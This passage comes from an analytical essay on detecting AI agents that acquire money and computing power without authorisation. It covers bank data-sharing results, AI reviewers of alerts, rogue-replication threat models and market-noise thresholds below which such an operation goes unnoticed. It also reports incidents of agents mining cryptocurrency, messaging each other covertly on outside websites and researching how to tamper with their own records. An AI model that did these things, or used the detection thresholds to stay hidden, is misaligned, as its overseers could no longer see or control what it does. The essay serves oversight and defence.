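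Sellers must also be able to tell that a customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues would not ask people who shop for themselves for any new identification, so an unregistered agent using an ordinary web browser could pass as a person and avoid being asked for credentials. To close that gap, sellers would have to either ask human customers to identify themselves too, at least for large purchases of computing power, or go back to looking for behaviour that doesn't seem human.

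## Could integration make dangerous acquisition easier to detect?

Integration could help defenders because an agent that uses a connection built for machines can leave the seller a much better record than a human customer would, although a seller may not recognise an agent that shops through an ordinary browser. AI systems can also read such records faster than people can. A catastrophic plan may need more money and chips than anyone could hide, and businesses may never delegate as much as the forecasts assume. If enough of this is true, gatekeepers could catch more attempts at dangerous acquisition than they used to, even after losing their old warning signs.

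### Fuller records in separate hands

When an engineer at the crop-forecast company rented servers, he often didn't record why. An agent doing the same job can log every tool it uses, with the time, input and result, and often its written reasoning. The entries share a format, so the company can search a year of them in minutes. Alibaba's developers traced the cryptocurrency mining to ROME by comparing such a log with firewall alerts.

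Outsiders can sometimes find traces too. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site. The report was based on the work of six independent investigators, who could find the messages without seeing OpenAI's logs because the agents had written on other people's websites.

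However, no single defender has all the records. The crop-forecast company has its agent's log and a list of approved jobs. The cloud provider knows what the servers did, the bank knows who received money, and the model's developer may have the agent's reasoning. Improving each set of records doesn't help a defender who needs to compare two sets but can see only one. Some records may also be false. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that around one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to tamper with their own records.

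### What joining the records gained in Project Hertha

*Project Hertha* measured how much banks could gain from records they don't hold. It was a joint experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that tests new technology. A bank knows a lot about its own customers but little about the accounts they pay at other banks. The operator of a payment system, the network that carries money between banks, can see both ends of each payment but knows much less about the people involved. In the experiment, the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and a code in place of each party's name.

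The project team could not get real data of this kind, so it created a year of artificial payments modelled on the United Kingdom, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. It added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. The team trained its models on seven types of scheme using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months. It left the other three types out of training to test whether the models could detect types of scheme they had not been trained on.

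Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it considered riskiest. The table gives the share of illicit accounts that each approach caught.

| Approach | Familiar schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment system using anomaly detection, without past cases | 8% | 5% | 6% |

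About 1% of accounts were illicit and each model flagged 1%, so these figures are also roughly the share of flags that were correct. When banks used the payment system's scores, nearly half of the flags would have been correct. That is very good by the standards of real banks, where as many as 95% of alerts may be false, according to the report.

Joining the records improved detection by five percentage points, which meant finding 12% more illicit accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this gain "material, but small". The gain was larger for new schemes, and the shared scores doubled detection accuracy for some schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. An earlier project, Aurora, found a threefold improvement and 80% fewer false positives. But Aurora compared joint analysis with banks that worked separately and used fixed rules, whereas Hertha's banks already had machine learning,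 so part of Aurora's gain may have come from better software rather than shared records.

The last row of the table matters more for catastrophic plans, because banks have many past cases of money laundering but nobody has a collection of past AI catastrophes to train a model on. Without past cases to learn from, the anomaly detector flagged whatever was rare, and between 92% and 95% of its flags were wrong. The models trained on familiar schemes did catch 31% of the accounts in new ones, so training on one kind of laundering helps to detect another. But a model trained on laundering is unlikely to flag a buyer who spends clean money on something dangerous.

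Hertha also left out business accounts, where most purchases by companies' agents would appear. The experts who advised the team may have imagined criminal networks that were neater than real ones, and the experiment covered a single country. The BIS Innovation Hub still listed the project as ongoing in June 2025.

Sharing real records would be harder than sharing artificial ones. In Aurora's first phase, the BIS Innovation Hub identified legal, regulatory, data-protection and technical problems. Hertha avoided some of these by having the operator send each bank a risk score instead of its customers' data. Cloud providers could perhaps do something similar, but they would first have to agree on what to score. Banks would also have to tell the operator which flagged accounts turned out to be illicit, because its models need that feedback to keep working.

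### AI reviewers

Fuller records are of little use if nobody reads them, and human reviewers are scarce. AI review could expand with the number of records, since a company can run more copies of a model as needed.

Take the supplier whose 100,000 monthly purchases produced 2,004 alerts, of which four were real. Suppose an AI reviewer closes 95% of the false alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones. The human reviewer then receives about 104 alerts, which take around 17 hours to review instead of 334. The supplier catches 3.6 of the five illicit purchases on average, compared with 1.3 when it raised its threshold to cut false alarms. The two percentages are assumptions, but even a much less accurate AI reviewer would do better than the stricter threshold.

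Better models can also improve the scores that produce the alerts. Hertha compared its standard machine-learning model with a deep-learning model that works directly on transaction data, using average precision, a zero-to-one measure of how well a model ranks illicit accounts above legitimate ones. On the payment system's data, deep learning raised average precision from 0.40 to 0.46 overall and from 0.10 to 0.23 for new schemes. When banks also used the payment system's scores, it rose from 0.50 to 0.53 overall. This is good evidence that newer models detect more, at least in artificial data. But the models only scored accounts, so the results don't show how often an AI investigating alerts would close a real case by mistake.

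AI companies have used AI to investigate their own agents, as OpenAI did with its 7 billion logs. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. According to ITPro, the search missed some transcripts in which a model also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The search was still useful, because people would have needed far longer to read that many transcripts. But the missed transcripts show why someone should check what an AI reviewer examined as well as what it concluded.

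A second AI reviewer may help less than it seems to. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of dangerous orders and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they run on similar models and make the same mistakes, 10% will still get through. Catalini and colleagues warned about this shared weakness, which can also arise between a buyer's agent and a seller's reviewer.

How serious this is depends on how often both models get the same case wrong. A bank or supplier could measure this by giving both reviewers the same old cases and counting those that both got wrong. Giving the reviewers different evidence would help reduce these shared mistakes. A model that compares an order with the company's approved budget may detect a problem that an identical model missed when given only the order.

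### Does a large plan give itself away?

A dangerous plan that better records and reviewers miss while it is small might become visible as it grows. In 2024, people in AI safety debated one such case, "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves, earn money and buy computing power without anyone's control. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that people were neglecting this threat and that the world was approaching a point of no return. Segerie thought much depended on whether an agent could earn as much per hour as its chips cost to rent. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, though its authors disagreed about how likely it was.

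Critics on online forums doubted that such agents could grow very large. One argued that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power, and that a bigger operation is easier to find and shut down. Another expected the agents to spend much of their effort surviving at the fringes of society, while trying to keep up with AI developers that had far more chips.

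Others replied that some providers barely checked who their customers were. One participant had rented 24 H100 chips the week before without any identity check. But the main participant arguing that the threat was real thought the world could keep rogue agents away from most of its chips. Both sides therefore accepted that defenders could limit the size of a rogue operation. They disagreed more about whether defenders could find every part of it, and about how much harm a small operation could do.

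Integration could make it harder for rogue agents to earn money. If businesses run many agents, competition should push the price of an agent's work down towards the cost of its chips. Suppose a rogue agent rents a chip for $2.50 an hour and earns $5 an hour with it. Each hour of work leaves $2.50, enough to rent a second chip for an hour. If competition reduces its earnings to $2.60 an hour, it must work 25 hours to pay for one extra chip-hour, so it grows much more slowly. This argument assumes that agents do ordinary paid work and rent their chips, so it doesn't apply to agents that steal money or computing power.

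### How the surrounding market hides an operation

The size at which an operation stands out depends on how much the rest of the market varies. Suppose each customer of a cloud market uses 50 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 10 from week to week. If the customers vary independently, the standard deviation of the total for n customers is 10 × √n chips. Someone who sees only the weekly total, and looks for changes of three standard deviations, will notice an extra

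3 × 10 × √n chips

If all customers instead raise and lower their use together, perhaps because a new model has come out, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n and the formula becomes 3 × 10 × n.

| Customers | Average total | Extra chips needed to stand out if customers vary independently | The same if customers vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |

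Real markets lie between the last two columns. When the market grows a hundredfold, the number of chips that can go unnoticed grows between tenfold and a hundredfold. If customers varied independently, an unauthorised operation with 2,000 chips would stand out in the small market but not in the large one. A provider that knows who controls each account can detect much smaller operations, because it can examine each customer's total instead of the whole market's.

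A larger market may only delay discovery. If an operation starts with ten chips and doubles every three months, it passes 300 chips after about 15 months and 3,000 after about 25, so in the independent case the hundredfold larger market delays discovery by about ten months. Growth also makes the operation more expensive. At $2.50 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost about $2.2 billion a year, and tax authorities, banks and suppliers are likely to notice the income needed to pay for them.

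The scale argument is therefore persuasive when a plan has to rent computing power for hundreds of millions of copies. It is much weaker if a modest amount of property is enough, as Karnofsky suggests, or if the plan can do serious harm during those ten months. It also doesn't apply to a small purchase of something dangerous, which sellers have to catch by checking the item.

### What has changed since 2024

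Early evidence on whether agents could replicate themselves was reassuring. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used their RepliBench tests on five models and concluded in 2025 that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* put GPT-5 well below the level needed. GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, while the estimated threshold was tasks lasting weeks.

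Those judgments quickly became outdated. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated self-replication in tests, though it notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how public information could reveal a loss of control, still found in June that agents could not replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one.

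The 2026 incidents also weakened the critics' argument about buying computing power. The agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't buy any and, as ITWeb points out, earned nothing and held no funds. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months using a persistent botnet, a network of computers controlled without their owners' permission. Amodei was arguing for slower AI development, but his forecast also describes agents taking computing power without paying for it.

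Criminals are also building agents that run on other people's computing power. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions for one such agent in the summer of 2026, using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. A decoy has no legitimate customers, so its legitimate traffic stays near zero however many businesses adopt agents. The researchers still had to work out which of more than 127,000 requests mattered.

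The critics' point about size has held up better. OpenAI's agents drew attention when their heavy use crashed the package store. A few agents that used it less might have gone unnoticed for longer. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that agents may leave obvious traces when they first seek power, and that more capable ones may learn to leave fewer. If so, defenders can best learn what such attempts look like while the agents making them are still fairly clumsy.

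### Businesses may keep a person in charge

All of this assumes that businesses will let agents acquire resources on a large scale. So far most seem cautious. Evidence from Stein and from Davidovic and Tourpe suggests that people still intervene often and usually finalise purchases themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about agents that could pay for their own operation, notes that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools. If that remains true, an account that pays for its own servers with no person behind it will still look unusual, and step 4 of the argument against chokepoints will fail.

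The 2026 incidents gave businesses a reason to be more careful. OpenAI has tightened its own rules, and at least one global financial institution has stopped agents from making sensitive transactions, though not necessarily because of the incidents. These examples show that organisations can take access away from agents, but they aren't evidence that many retailers or manufacturers have withdrawn purchasing agents. An agent that reorders paper also poses much less risk to a company than one that OpenAI has trained to attack software.

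Limited delegation can also produce heavy traffic. Suppose a cloud provider receives 10 million orders a month and agents place only 1% of them. That is still 100,000 orders, and a detector that wrongly flags 2% of them will produce about 2,000 false alarms. The provider benefits from the low share only if it can recognise the agents' orders and has the resources to treat them differently.

Delegation could grow without any company deciding to delegate more. ITWeb argues that a business can already buy everything an agent needs to support itself, through separate purchases that each seem reasonable. One manager might approve a payment tool, and another might let the agent rent servers when demand rises. Each manager may assume someone else is checking what the agent does with its new access.

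### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Repeating Hertha with real business accounts, some of them run by agents, would be a good test. If the share of illicit accounts that banks catch holds steady or rises as agents place more of the orders, without more false alarms, that would strongly support the optimists. A falling share would support those who expect integration to weaken chokepoints, especially if it fell most for schemes that were new to the models.

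Organisations with heavy agent traffic could also stage the same harmless misuse every year and publish how much of it their staff and AI reviewers catch. The most useful evidence on the scale argument will be how large the next unauthorised operation is when someone finds it. It would support the critics of 2024 if a payment company or cloud provider found the operation at a few dozen chips, but count against them if it had reached thousands of chips or if its victims noticed first.

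Measuring delegation would require asking businesses what share of their spending an agent can commit without a person's approval. If that share stays low among large cloud customers for several years, even as agents become more reliable, it would suggest that chokepoints will widen later than the adoption figures imply. If it rises quickly among those customers, low national averages will give their providers little reassurance.
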